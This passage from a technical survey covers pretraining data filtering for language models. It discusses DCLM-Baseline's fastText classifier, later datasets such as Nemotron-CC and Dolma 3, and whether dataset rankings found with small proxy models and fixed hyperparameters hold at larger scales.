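The winner is also one of the simplest. FastText is a text classifier that learns a list of numbers for every word and, in this version, every pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages these lists and applies a linear formula to the average. With only two classes, that amounts to giving each word or pair g a single weight w(g):

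P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the average of w(g) over the page

Training adjusts the weights until the good examples score near 1 and the bad examples near 0. The classifier does not measure whether a page is well argued or accurate, and it uses word order only within pairs of words. Unlike AskLLM, it takes little enough compute to run on billions of pages.

Its one-point lead over the runner-up is not secure. In the deduplication experiments, Li and colleagues describe a gap of exactly this size, at the same scale, as within the normal variation between runs. The choice of good examples had a larger effect. Each classifier trained on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad examples, and the bad ones were always random pages from the cleaned crawl. These are the results at the 7B-1x scale:

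| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Instruction data and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| Instruction data and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, web pages shared on Reddit, and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

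The instruction data comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests paired with model answers. Li and colleagues also took well-liked questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and paired each with its top-scoring answer.

With the same training settings and no classifier, the model scored 38.3 on CORE. The classifiers trained on Wikipedia, on pages shared on Reddit and on the mixture with books all led to lower scores. Choosing text that looks like an encyclopedia evidently doesn't improve results on these tests. The examples that worked best are questions with helpful answers, and most of the tests consist of questions, so part of the gain may come from the match in format.

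The classifier also owes a debt to closed models, as DataComp's best filter did. OpenHermes consists partly of text generated by OpenAI's models.

The strictest threshold in the table, 10%, performed best. An even stricter one might do better, and the best value presumably depends on how much text the model needs, as it did in DataComp. Li and colleagues named the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline.

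### Adding curated sources

Developers often mix crawled pages with sources they trust. To test this habit at the 1B-1x scale, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training data with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and computer code:

| Crawled data | CORE, crawl only | CORE, with curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama (crawled part) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
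| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The extra sources helped less when the crawled data was better, and they lowered DCLM-Baseline's score by 1.2 points, which is not much larger than the noise. But when Li and colleagues filtered the extra sources with the same classifier and added them one at a time, each of the four still lowered the score, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

The result depends on the tests, though. CORE has little mathematics and no programming, so code takes up space in the training data without raising the score. To train a model that could also handle mathematics and code, Li and colleagues added specialised data for both.

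### What people think is good text

Li and colleagues tested whether filters that agree with people's judgments produce better models. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether 499 random documents were good or bad for training, and three people judged each one. They rated a recipe for five-spice noodles as good, for example, and a notice about a telephone prayer line as bad. All three judges agreed on 281 of the documents.

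For each filter, Li and colleagues then computed how often it ranks a good document above a bad one (its ROC-AUC). Agreement with the human judges did not predict the quality of the model. AskLLM agreed with them best, with an ROC-AUC of about 82%, but its dataset gave a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both had an ROC-AUC of about 73%, yet several fastText datasets gave CORE scores above 31.

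Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would choose too narrow a range of text. Five hundred documents is a small sample, and whether a document is "good for training" is a vague question. Whether a page explains how to make a nerve agent is a much clearer one, so experts would probably agree more often about hazards. Even so, agreement with experts might not show which filter removes the knowledge from the model, because a page that no expert would flag may still supply a missing piece.

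### The 7B model

In the cleanest comparison at the largest scale, DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that keeps web pages with a high rating for educational value, scored 41.9 and 37.3%. Li and colleagues then trained a 7B model on almost ten times as much text:

1. They combined DCLM-Baseline with sets of code and mathematics and trained on 2 trillion tokens.
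2. They continued from there in two separate runs, of 200 billion and 270 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate almost to zero. In both runs, 30% of the data was mathematics and the rest was a stricter selection from DCLM-Baseline, the top 7% instead of the top 10%.
3. They averaged the weights of the two resulting models.
4. They trained for about another 100 billion tokens so that the model could handle longer documents.

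The finished DCLM model was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64% on MMLU. MAP-Neo, the previous best model with public training data, scored 57% after training on 4.5 trillion. Mistral 7B scored 63%, and Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model. Qwen-2 7B scored highest, at 72%.

The 64% score reflects a second training step as well as DCLM-Baseline. Before that step, the model scored about 52%, no better than the 7B-2x model, which was trained on a seventh as much text. The second step lowered the learning rate, which normally raises scores, and changed the data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from better data selection. The model also solved only about 2% of grade-school word problems until further training on instructions raised that to 52.5%.

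### Safety

Li and colleagues leave safety, fairness and other languages for later work. They used a blocklist of web addresses but did nothing else to remove toxic or sensitive text from DCLM-Baseline. EXTENDED has a few tests of social bias and one of recognising private information, but none of dangerous knowledge. The nearest are the biology and chemistry questions in its general science tests, where a higher score counts as better.

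In an appendix, DCLM compares its 7B model with three others on bias, toxicity and copying. When prompted with the opening of a possibly offensive text, the DCLM model produced toxic continuations 7% of the time, against 9% for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. It was worse at recognising toxic comments, with 53% correct against 74% for Llama 3. The four models were trained with different recipes, so these differences cannot show the effect of any filter.

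### Later datasets

DCLM-Baseline's main weakness is its size. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that it discards about 90% of the text that reaches its classifier, and that most of what remains is near-duplicates. Of its 3.8 trillion tokens, only about 1 trillion are unique. By 2024, developers were training models on 15 trillion, which would mean about fifteen passes over the same text. Su and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, trained 8B models on 1 trillion tokens each. They changed only the crawled part, 73% of the mix:

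| Crawled data | Total tokens | Unique real tokens | MMLU | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1 |

The full Nemotron-CC matches DCLM-Baseline and contains more than four times as much unique text. One reason is that Su and colleagues scored every page with three classifiers, including DCLM's own, and used the highest score. The classifiers disagree often enough that this finds many good pages a single classifier would miss. The same method could suit a hazard filter, where the main worry is missing hazardous pages.

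Su and colleagues also had a language model rewrite pages. Almost half of the high-quality part consists of synthetic questions and answers about a page, some of them multiple-choice, which probably helps on a multiple-choice test like MMLU. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, offers some support for this. In short training runs, the question-and-answer set improved scores on several groups of tests, while the other kinds of rewritten text in Nemotron-CC did worse than ordinary pages.

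Olmo 3's training data, Dolma 3, builds on DCLM. Its developers reused text from DCLM-Pool, added crawls up to the end of 2024, followed nearly the same cleaning rules, and trained a fastText classifier on DCLM's good examples plus two sets of chatbot conversations. The main difference is that DCLM keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages and treats them all alike, while the Olmo developers repeated the best pages up to seven times and included weaker ones once or not at all. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, this worked better than taking the top quarter. *Olmo 3* does not include a full-size comparison of Dolma 3 with DCLM-Baseline under one recipe, so we can't tell from the final models' scores which dataset is better.

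By 2026, DCLM-Baseline was no longer the strongest open dataset, but developers still used it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a training mix that includes it alongside Dolma 3 and FineWeb-Edu. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists newer versions of Nemotron-CC among its sources. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares model architectures, trained all 64 of its models on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. It notes that the seven-point spread between datasets in Nvidia's tests is larger than the gain from the architectural change it was studying. This is a good argument for holding the data fixed when comparing architectures and the model fixed when comparing datasets.

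DCLM also remains the usual point of comparison for new pipelines. *FLUX* (2026) reports 32.14% on MMLU for a 3B model, against 31.98% for DCLM's pipeline. The 0.16-point gap is too small to be meaningful, but FLUX also extracted 25% more usable text from the same crawl, which is an advantage when text is scarce.

When text is scarce enough, filtering for quality can stop helping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models for many passes on small samples from DCLM-Pool, starting at 670 million tokens. Given enough passes, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. The paper judged them mostly by how well they predicted other text. DataComp's image models had shown a similar reversal under long training. Entrants to DCLM never reach that point, because they start with 57 tokens for every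 one they train on.

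## Whether rankings at small compute scales hold at larger ones

The small compute scales in DataComp and DCLM let groups without a large cluster take part, and they help predict the results of large runs. A developer can test twenty candidate datasets on small models, then train the large model only on the best one. At DCLM's smallest scale, twenty runs take about a fourteenth of the GPU time of a single run at the largest.

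Both uses assume that the dataset that wins at a small scale also wins at a large one. If it often doesn't, the winners of the small tracks are of little use to anyone training a large model. Li and colleagues call this a potential pitfall of their design.

### Rankings in DataComp

Gadre and colleagues tested the assumption with rank correlations. A rank correlation looks only at the order in which two experiments place the same entries. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual version, Spearman's, is

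ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). These are the results for DataComp's baseline filters:

| Scales compared | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| small and medium | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| medium and large | 0.847 | 0.876 |
| small and large | 0.811 | 0.708 |

Rankings agree least between the two scales that are furthest apart. The comparison leaves out the xlarge scale because Gadre and colleagues ran only seven baselines there. They also ran six of those seven at the large scale, and the six rank in the same order on the 38-test average at both scales, apart from one tie.

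So the rankings mostly hold. But the baselines differ a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and an entrant cares most about the order of the best few. Here the small scale gave the wrong answer:

| Filter | small | medium | large | xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.258 | 0.437 | 0.621 |
| LAION-2B rule | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.501 | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 0.173 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.650 |
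| Combined (image-based and CLIP score) | 0.144 | 0.328 | 0.537 | 0.663 |

The combined filter trailed by 0.029 at the small scale, tied at the medium scale, and led by 0.008 and 0.013 at the next two, so the gap moved in its favor at every step. A different random seed changes this average by at most about 0.006, so chance probably doesn't explain the early deficit. An entrant who tested these filters only at the small scale would have dropped the combined one and never built DataComp-1B.

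### Repetition and the strictness of the filter

Repetition is an obvious possible explanation for the reversal. The combined filter leads to about nine passes over the data, compared with 3.3 for filtering by CLIP score alone. These numbers are the same at every scale because DataComp's pool and training budget grow together, so repetition can explain the reversal only if nine passes over a small dataset do more harm than nine passes over a large one.

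The random subsets, which isolate the harm from repetition, suggest that repetition hurts proportionally less at larger scales. At the small scale, ten passes over a random tenth of the pool cut ImageNet accuracy from 2.5% to 1.0%, a loss of more than half. Accuracy fell from 17.6% to 10.7% at the medium scale. At the large scale it fell from 45.9% to 42.6%, and the model's average across 38 tests did not fall.

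Goyal offers a mathematical account of this. Suppose that a model's error after n samples is

y = a·nᵇ + d

where d is the error that no amount of data removes and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the more useful the data. Goyal assumes that each repetition weakens b:

b after k repetitions = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

The half-life τ is the number of repetitions that halves the data's usefulness. CLIP learns by comparing pairs, so N pairs give roughly N² comparisons, and Goyal derives that τ grows in proportion to the size of the pool. If τ is 4 in a small pool, the data has a quarter of its original usefulness on the ninth pass. In a pool ten times as large, τ is 40 and the data still has 87% of its usefulness on that pass. The data kept by the stricter filter therefore loses less usefulness to repetition as the pool grows.

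This fits the DataComp results but does not prove it. Goyal fitted the model on the medium pool and left open whether the fitted values hold for a pool 100 times the size. DataComp also uses bigger image encoders at the two largest scales. However, the combined filter made up its whole deficit between the small and medium scales, which use the same encoder.

In Goyal's own experiments, the opposite happened, and the best filter became looser as compute increased. In one set, Goyal ranked the medium pool's pairs by T-MARS, a version of the CLIP score that ignores text inside the picture. According to the fitted curves, keeping the top 10% works best up to about 100 million training samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The two results are compatible because Goyal held the pool at 128 million pairs while training for longer, so extra compute meant more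 repetition, whereas in DataComp it comes with a larger pool. Developers who have already downloaded most of the usable web are closer to Goyal's case, and DataComp's tracks could lead them to filter too strictly.

For language models, the evidence on strictness is less consistent. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares strictly filtered text, repeated, with larger sets of lower quality, and reports diminishing returns from too much repetition whichever dataset it used. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to test questions and fits a formula for the best share to keep. With DCLM's version of RefinedWeb as the pool, the formula is

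best share (%) = 0.006 × C^0.14

where C is the number of training operations. This gives about 3% for the compute of DCLM's smallest scale and 7% for the largest. With Nemotron-CC as the pool the exponent is 0.25, so the best share rises faster. If the formula is right, an entrant who tunes a threshold at the smallest scale and carries it upwards will throw away too much. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which tested the thresholds of ordinary quality classifiers at several model sizes and training lengths, found no clear trend once it allowed for noise. It suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation.

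*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports the most extreme reversal, in which unfiltered text beat filtered text after enough passes. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool puts the crossover near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest training runs and 100 million times DCLM's largest scale, so this reversal should not affect DCLM's rankings.

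### Correlations in DCLM

Li and colleagues trained models on ten datasets at four scales and compared the CORE scores at each smaller scale with those at 7B-1x:

| Smaller scale | Share of the H100 hours of a 7B-1x run | Pearson's r with 7B-1x |
|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 0.7% | 0.838 |
| 1B-1x | 6.5% | 0.956 |
| 3B-1x | 20% | 0.982 |

They describe these figures as high rank correlation, but Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it depends on the sizes of the gaps between points as well as their order. One outlier can produce a high r even if all the other points are in the wrong order.

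In an invented example, datasets A, B, C and D score 20, 21, 22 and 30 with a small model and 34, 33, 32 and 44 with a large one. Pearson's r is 0.95 because D is far ahead with both models. The rank correlation is only 0.2 because the order of A, B and C is reversed.

DCLM's ten datasets include C4, Dolma, RedPajama, RefinedWeb and several of the organisers' own variants. The organisers' variants generally score higher, so some of the correlation between scales must come from that gap. Scores at 3B-1x track those at 7B-1x so closely that only datasets with similar scores could have changed places. Scores at 400M-1x have a correlation of 0.838 with those at 7B-1x, which leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.838²) and allows larger ranking errors. The comparison also stops at 7B-1x, so it does not cover the 7B-2x scale or the much longer training of the final DCLM model.

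### How often a small run picks the winner

Ten datasets are too few to show how often small experiments give the wrong ranking. To study this, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built *DataDecide*, a collection of models trained on 25 corpora. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours.

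The corpora include C4, RefinedWeb, two versions of FineWeb, Dolma with and without sources such as code and Reddit, and DCLM-Baseline under several quality classifiers and thresholds. Three more corpora mix Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. Every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio in DCLM's 1x scales. To save compute, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early for all models below 1 billion parameters.

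Their main measure is decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which the small experiment picks the winner at the larger scale:

decision accuracy = (pairs with the same winner at both scales) / (all pairs)

The four invented datasets form six pairs. The small model correctly ranks D above A, B and C, but gets the other three pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy is 3/6, or 50%, no better than chance, even though Pearson's r is 0.95.

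The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Magnusson and colleagues defined the true winner of each pair as the corpus with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters, over three seeds and ten multiple-choice tests. Results at 150 million parameters matched the true winner in about 80% of pairs, leaving about 60 wrong, and used 2% of the compute. The ratio of compute between DCLM's 400M-1x and 3B-1x scales is similar.

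Decision accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on the prediction. At equal compute, a half-trained larger model was about as informative as a fully trained smaller one.

### Scaling laws did no better

Ranking datasets at one size has a built-in limit. If dataset A leads at 150 million parameters but B improves faster and overtakes it by 1 billion, a ranking at 150 million has to be wrong. A scaling law, a curve fitted to results at several sizes, could in principle predict the crossover. Magnusson and colleagues fitted one in two steps for each corpus:

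loss = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts how the model's loss on the test answers falls as compute C grows, and the second turns that loss into accuracy. The other letters are fitted constants. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none gave better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute.

The default version missed the true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and the best version missed it by 2.6. Errors of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar datasets. The fitted trends often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell true crossovers from noise. Better scaling laws may still help, and anyone can test new ones on the released models.

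### Which tests give an early signal

The ten tests differed widely in how much compute they needed to give useful predictions. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute gave consistent predictions. MMLU also needed little compute. HellaSwag needed far more, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, was hard to predict at any size. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, was almost no use for prediction until the predicting run was nearly as large as the target.

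DCLM's small models score near chance on MMLU. Magnusson and colleagues scored the full text of each answer, as LightEval does, which may explain their good result on MMLU.

They also tried replacing accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.30, and better training data raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.20 without changing the other. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy is the same, but the probability of the correct answer has doubled. With such measures, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using only 0.01% of the target compute. Accuracy on the programming tests had been almost no guide because the small models could solve hardly any of the problems.

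Plain accuracy tended to become a better predictor than probability as the small run approached the size of the target. On two mathematics tests, predictions stayed near chance unless Magnusson and colleagues also used probability to judge the large models, in which case the predictions no longer concerned how many problems a model solves.

One of their measures adds up the probabilities the model gives to all the answers, right and wrong. They suggest it may reflect how much the model has read about the subject, since even the wrong answers are usually on topic. A hazard filter is supposed to reduce how much a model reads about hazardous subjects, so the measure might show a difference between filters in models too small to answer the questions.

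### Noise between and within runs

Scores also vary with the random seed, and for some corpora the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests, even at 1 billion parameters. A test predicts rankings at larger scales well when the gaps between datasets are large compared with this noise. MMLU predicts them well because its scores have little noise, and ARC Easy because its scores differ widely between datasets.

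Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a single number:

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between any two models) / (standard deviation over one model's last few checkpoints)

Heineman and colleagues first divide both quantities by the average score. Scores shift noticeably between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. To check whether variation between checkpoints could be used to estimate noise between runs, they trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Tests that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between runs. An entrant can therefore estimate the noise without extra training.

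Across tests, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither the signal nor the noise predicted it alone.

Heineman and colleagues then tried to raise the ratio. The biggest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. These are some of the decision accuracies from 150 million to 1 billion parameters:

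| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Their formula applies the same measure to both model sizes, so the right-hand column is about predicting which large model has the better bits per byte. That model may not be the one that solves more problems. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also helped, but less. For the 30-test average, it raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when the predictions were based on models with 60 million parameters.

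A narrower test is sometimes a better guide than a broad average. ARC Easy alone was more predictable than the average of 30 tests, and a selection of 16 MMLU subjects gave decisions 2.6 points more accurate than the full set. This is encouraging for hazard filters, which need a test on a narrow subject, as long as the differences between filters on that test are larger than the noise.

### Larger models and newer searches

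Checking a ranking directly requires training a large model on every dataset, including those expected to lose, which soon becomes too expensive. Heineman and colleagues extended their work to Olmo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. They used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict its average over 30 tests, with an error of 2.3% for the usual scores and 0.4% for bits per byte. But these models were all trained on the same corpus, so the result shows that small models can be used to predict a larger model's score, not that they can be used to rank two datasets.

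*AutoData* (2026) uses AI agents to write rules for selecting pretraining data, searching with a small model and then testing the rules on larger ones. On held-out text, the rules beat four other approaches in models with 8 to 20 layers. This advantage disappeared at 24 layers, where they did no better than using the source dataset, ClimbMix, unfiltered. On the CORE benchmark, the rules did best at every size except 16 layers.

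*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. It took seven selections of data found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on a 7-billion one. The same five came out on top at both sizes, but in a different order:

| Selection | Score at 1.5B | Score at 7B |
|---|---|---|
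| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |

Seven of these ten pairs ranked in the same order at 1.5B as at 7B. The swap between the first two selections means nothing, since they differ by 0.02 points at 7B. The swap between the third and fifth is more serious, because the fifth led by 2.8 points at 1.5B and trailed by 2.5 at 7B.

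Some reversals may also come from the training settings, so Wang and colleagues tune the large model separately for each dataset before ranking the results.

### What gap a leaderboard can resolve

Suppose two entries have one training run each and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the two datasets are equally good, the gap will be below about 2.8σ in 95% of cases. If each entry's score is averaged over n runs, this limit becomes about 2.8σ/√n.

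Magnusson and colleagues report a σ of up to 2 points on a single test, so two entries would have to differ by about 5.5 points to be told apart, or 3.2 if each has three runs. Averages are less noisy, and if the errors on ten such tests were independent, their average would have a σ of about 0.6 points and a threshold of 1.8. For ImageNet accuracy in DataComp, the threshold is roughly 0.6 points if we take the typical 0.2-point movement between seeds as σ.

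For DataComp's 38-test average, a lead of less than 0.006 is no evidence of a better dataset. For CORE at DCLM's 1B-1x scale, Li and colleagues regard a one-point gap as normal variation, so a lead from a single run has to be clearly larger than that to count as evidence. Three runs per entry would help, but while they take only 78 H100 hours at DCLM's smallest scale, they would take 21,900 at the largest.

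Running more seeds at a small scale cannot show that a ranking changes at larger ones. At DataComp's small scale, the combined filter trailed by 0.029, about five times the variation between seeds, yet the ranking reversed for larger models. A run at the next scale up is more informative because it shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Running both filters at the small and medium scales takes at most about 180 A100 hours, compared with 1,000 for one run at the large scale, and would have shown that the combined filter had caught up by the medium scale.

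## What a single frozen set of hyperparameters can get wrong

Even with many seeds and a large model, a frozen recipe can favour the wrong dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that the best hyperparameters depend on the data, so a dataset may win because it happens to suit the organisers' settings.

Their argument starts from how AI companies choose data. A data team trains small proxy models, all with the same hyperparameters, to predict which dataset would work best for a larger model. A second team then tunes the hyperparameters for the winning dataset before the large run. OpenAI, for example, based GPT-3's batch size (the amount of data in each training step) on a statistic that varies with the data.

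The benchmark and the company are therefore looking for different things:

frozen recipe: find the D that minimises L(D; λ₀)

tuned recipe: find the D that minimises min_λ L(D; λ)

L is the trained model's loss on held-out text, λ₀ is the organisers' fixed set of hyperparameters, and λ ranges over the settings a developer can try. The best dataset at λ₀ is also the best after tuning λ if the same dataset gives the lowest loss at every setting, but it may not be if the ranking of datasets depends on λ.

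### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Wang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with a variant filtered more strictly for repetition. DCLM's rules drop a document if, for instance, repeated ten-word phrases make up more than 10% of its characters. The variant lowers that limit to 3% and similarly tightens the limits for phrases of five to nine words.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 125 million parameters, on DCLM-Baseline and on a variant with stricter rules on repetition. They used two similar learning rates, both typical for a model of this size, and three random seeds. At the lower rate, DCLM-Baseline had the lower loss on text from the Pile, a collection drawn from many sources, and the higher average on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the variant did better on both measures. They think DCLM-Baseline's looser rules on repetition make it better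 suited to small learning rates.

These two datasets are nearly the same, so a reversal between them is not very surprising. A second experiment used six mixtures of web pages that differ more. The share of pages that a simple model trained on Wikipedia could predict fairly well ranged from 50% to 100%, and mixtures with more of these pages needed higher learning rates. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a learning rate of 0.003, the 70% mixture looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's, compared with a gap of a little over 0.2 between the best and worst mixtures. Learning rates below 0.001 gave the right order.

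DCLM also uses 0.003 at its three smallest scales, but with a different model, so the same number does not imply the same error.

### Why the learning rate matters

A single training step shows how a ranking can flip. The gradient g of the training loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so the step moves the model's weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. The held-out loss then changes by approximately

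ΔL ≈ −ηa + ½η²b, with a = ∇L · g and b = gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of the step, where a measures alignment, or how far lowering the training loss also lowers the held-out loss. The second term is the harm from overshooting, which depends on the curvature of the held-out loss, described by its matrix of second derivatives H. Halving η halves the first term but quarters the second, so alignment determines the ranking when η is very small, and curvature matters more as η grows.

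Here is an invented example with two datasets:

| Dataset | a | b | ΔL at η = 0.01 | ΔL at η = 0.1 | Best η | ΔL at best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | −0.028 | −0.10 | 0.075 | −0.11 |
| B | 2 | 10 | −0.020 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Dataset A lowers the loss more at the small rate and B at the larger one, with the crossover near 0.067.

### Training proxy models at a very small learning rate

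Tuning every proxy model separately would take many runs. Wang and colleagues suggest training each one once, at a learning rate so small that the curvature term has little effect. They recommend 0.00001 to 0.000001, compared with a usual 0.0003 for GPT-2 Small. The models learn too slowly to be useful themselves, but the data team needs only their ranking.

The expansion alone does not justify this remedy. In the example, A does better at the small rate, but B does better when each dataset has its own best rate. The largest possible improvement from one step is a²/(2b), which depends on curvature as well as alignment. The remedy works only if well-aligned datasets also tend to do well after tuning, which has to be tested by experiment.

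Wang and colleagues tested it on 23 datasets, which form 253 pairs. Ten were mixtures from the Pile, six were the mixtures of more and less predictable pages, and the rest were C4, RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and four stricter variants of DCLM-Baseline. For the larger models, they searched separately for each dataset over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

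When GPT-2 Small was trained with a very small learning rate, its ranking of datasets had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned 1-billion-parameter models. With GPT-2 Large as the tuned target, three proxy models had correlations below 0.75 at their standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. Choosing a dataset at the standard rate could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. The small rate also reduced variation between seeds. For a 70-million-parameter proxy, the correlation passed 0.95 after about a quarter of the training run.

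They also checked the mechanism by summing the alignment a over the first 2,000 steps. At learning rates where the proxy's own loss correlated with the tuned ranking at below 0.4, this sum still correlated with it at about 0.88.

This is good evidence for predicting loss on the Pile. It is weaker for other purposes, because ten of the 23 datasets come from the Pile, and results from training at a very small learning rate mostly reflect how closely the training text resembles the held-out text. However, rankings also improved on the five benchmarks and on nearly all the individual parts of the Pile.

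Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only the second layer and leave the first at its random starting weights. If the network is wide enough, the training long enough and the learning rate small enough, the dataset with the lower best achievable loss also gives the lower expected loss in the small run. The proof assumes that each dataset covers every possible input and has exactly one correct answer for each. Two such datasets can differ in their best achievable loss only if they contain different answers for the same inputs. A filter mainly changes which inputs the model sees, so the proof is a poor description of filtering. Random-feature models also differ from Transformers.

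Wang and colleagues' experiments stop at 1 billion parameters, and every run makes a single pass over its data. DCLM's baselines train in a similar way, but training on the data kept by DataComp's best filter takes about nine passes. Wang and colleagues leave repeated data for later work and regard the small learning rate as a stopgap until developers can optimise data and hyperparameters together.

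The remedy would be hard to use in a hazard-filter benchmark. Models trained at such a small learning rate learn few facts, so they would probably score near chance on questions about the target knowledge, as DCLM's smallest models do on MMLU. Organisers would have to measure the models' loss on dangerous text instead.

### What DCLM's organisers checked

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection. At the 1B-1x scale, they trained on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and obtained these CORE scores:

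| Setting | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay ÷ 10 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Weight decay × 10 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

(When they changed the learning rate, they adjusted the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant.)

The order is the same in every row, and it stays the same if each dataset gets its own best setting. This is good evidence that the choice of hyperparameters doesn't change the ranking of datasets that are far apart. But the gaps vary across settings, with DCLM-Baseline's lead over RedPajama ranging from 3.0 to 5.3 points and RedPajama's lead over C4 from 0.7 to 3.3. Some of that is noise, since one point is normal variation at this scale, but two datasets a point or two apart could plausibly change places under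 a different setting. On EXTENDED, C4 and RedPajama changed places in one of the five settings, by 0.1 points.

At the 7B-1x scale, Li and colleagues trained with and without the fastText quality classifier at two learning rates, again adjusting the weight decay. The classifier raised CORE by 2.7 points at a learning rate of 0.0003 and by 4.4 at 0.001. It raised MMLU by 3.8 points at the lower rate and 12.8 at the higher. The MMLU gain more than tripled, although Li and colleagues describe better data and better hyperparameters as largely independent improvements, which would imply about equal gains at both rates. Scores were still higher with the classifier at both rates, so the ranking did not change.

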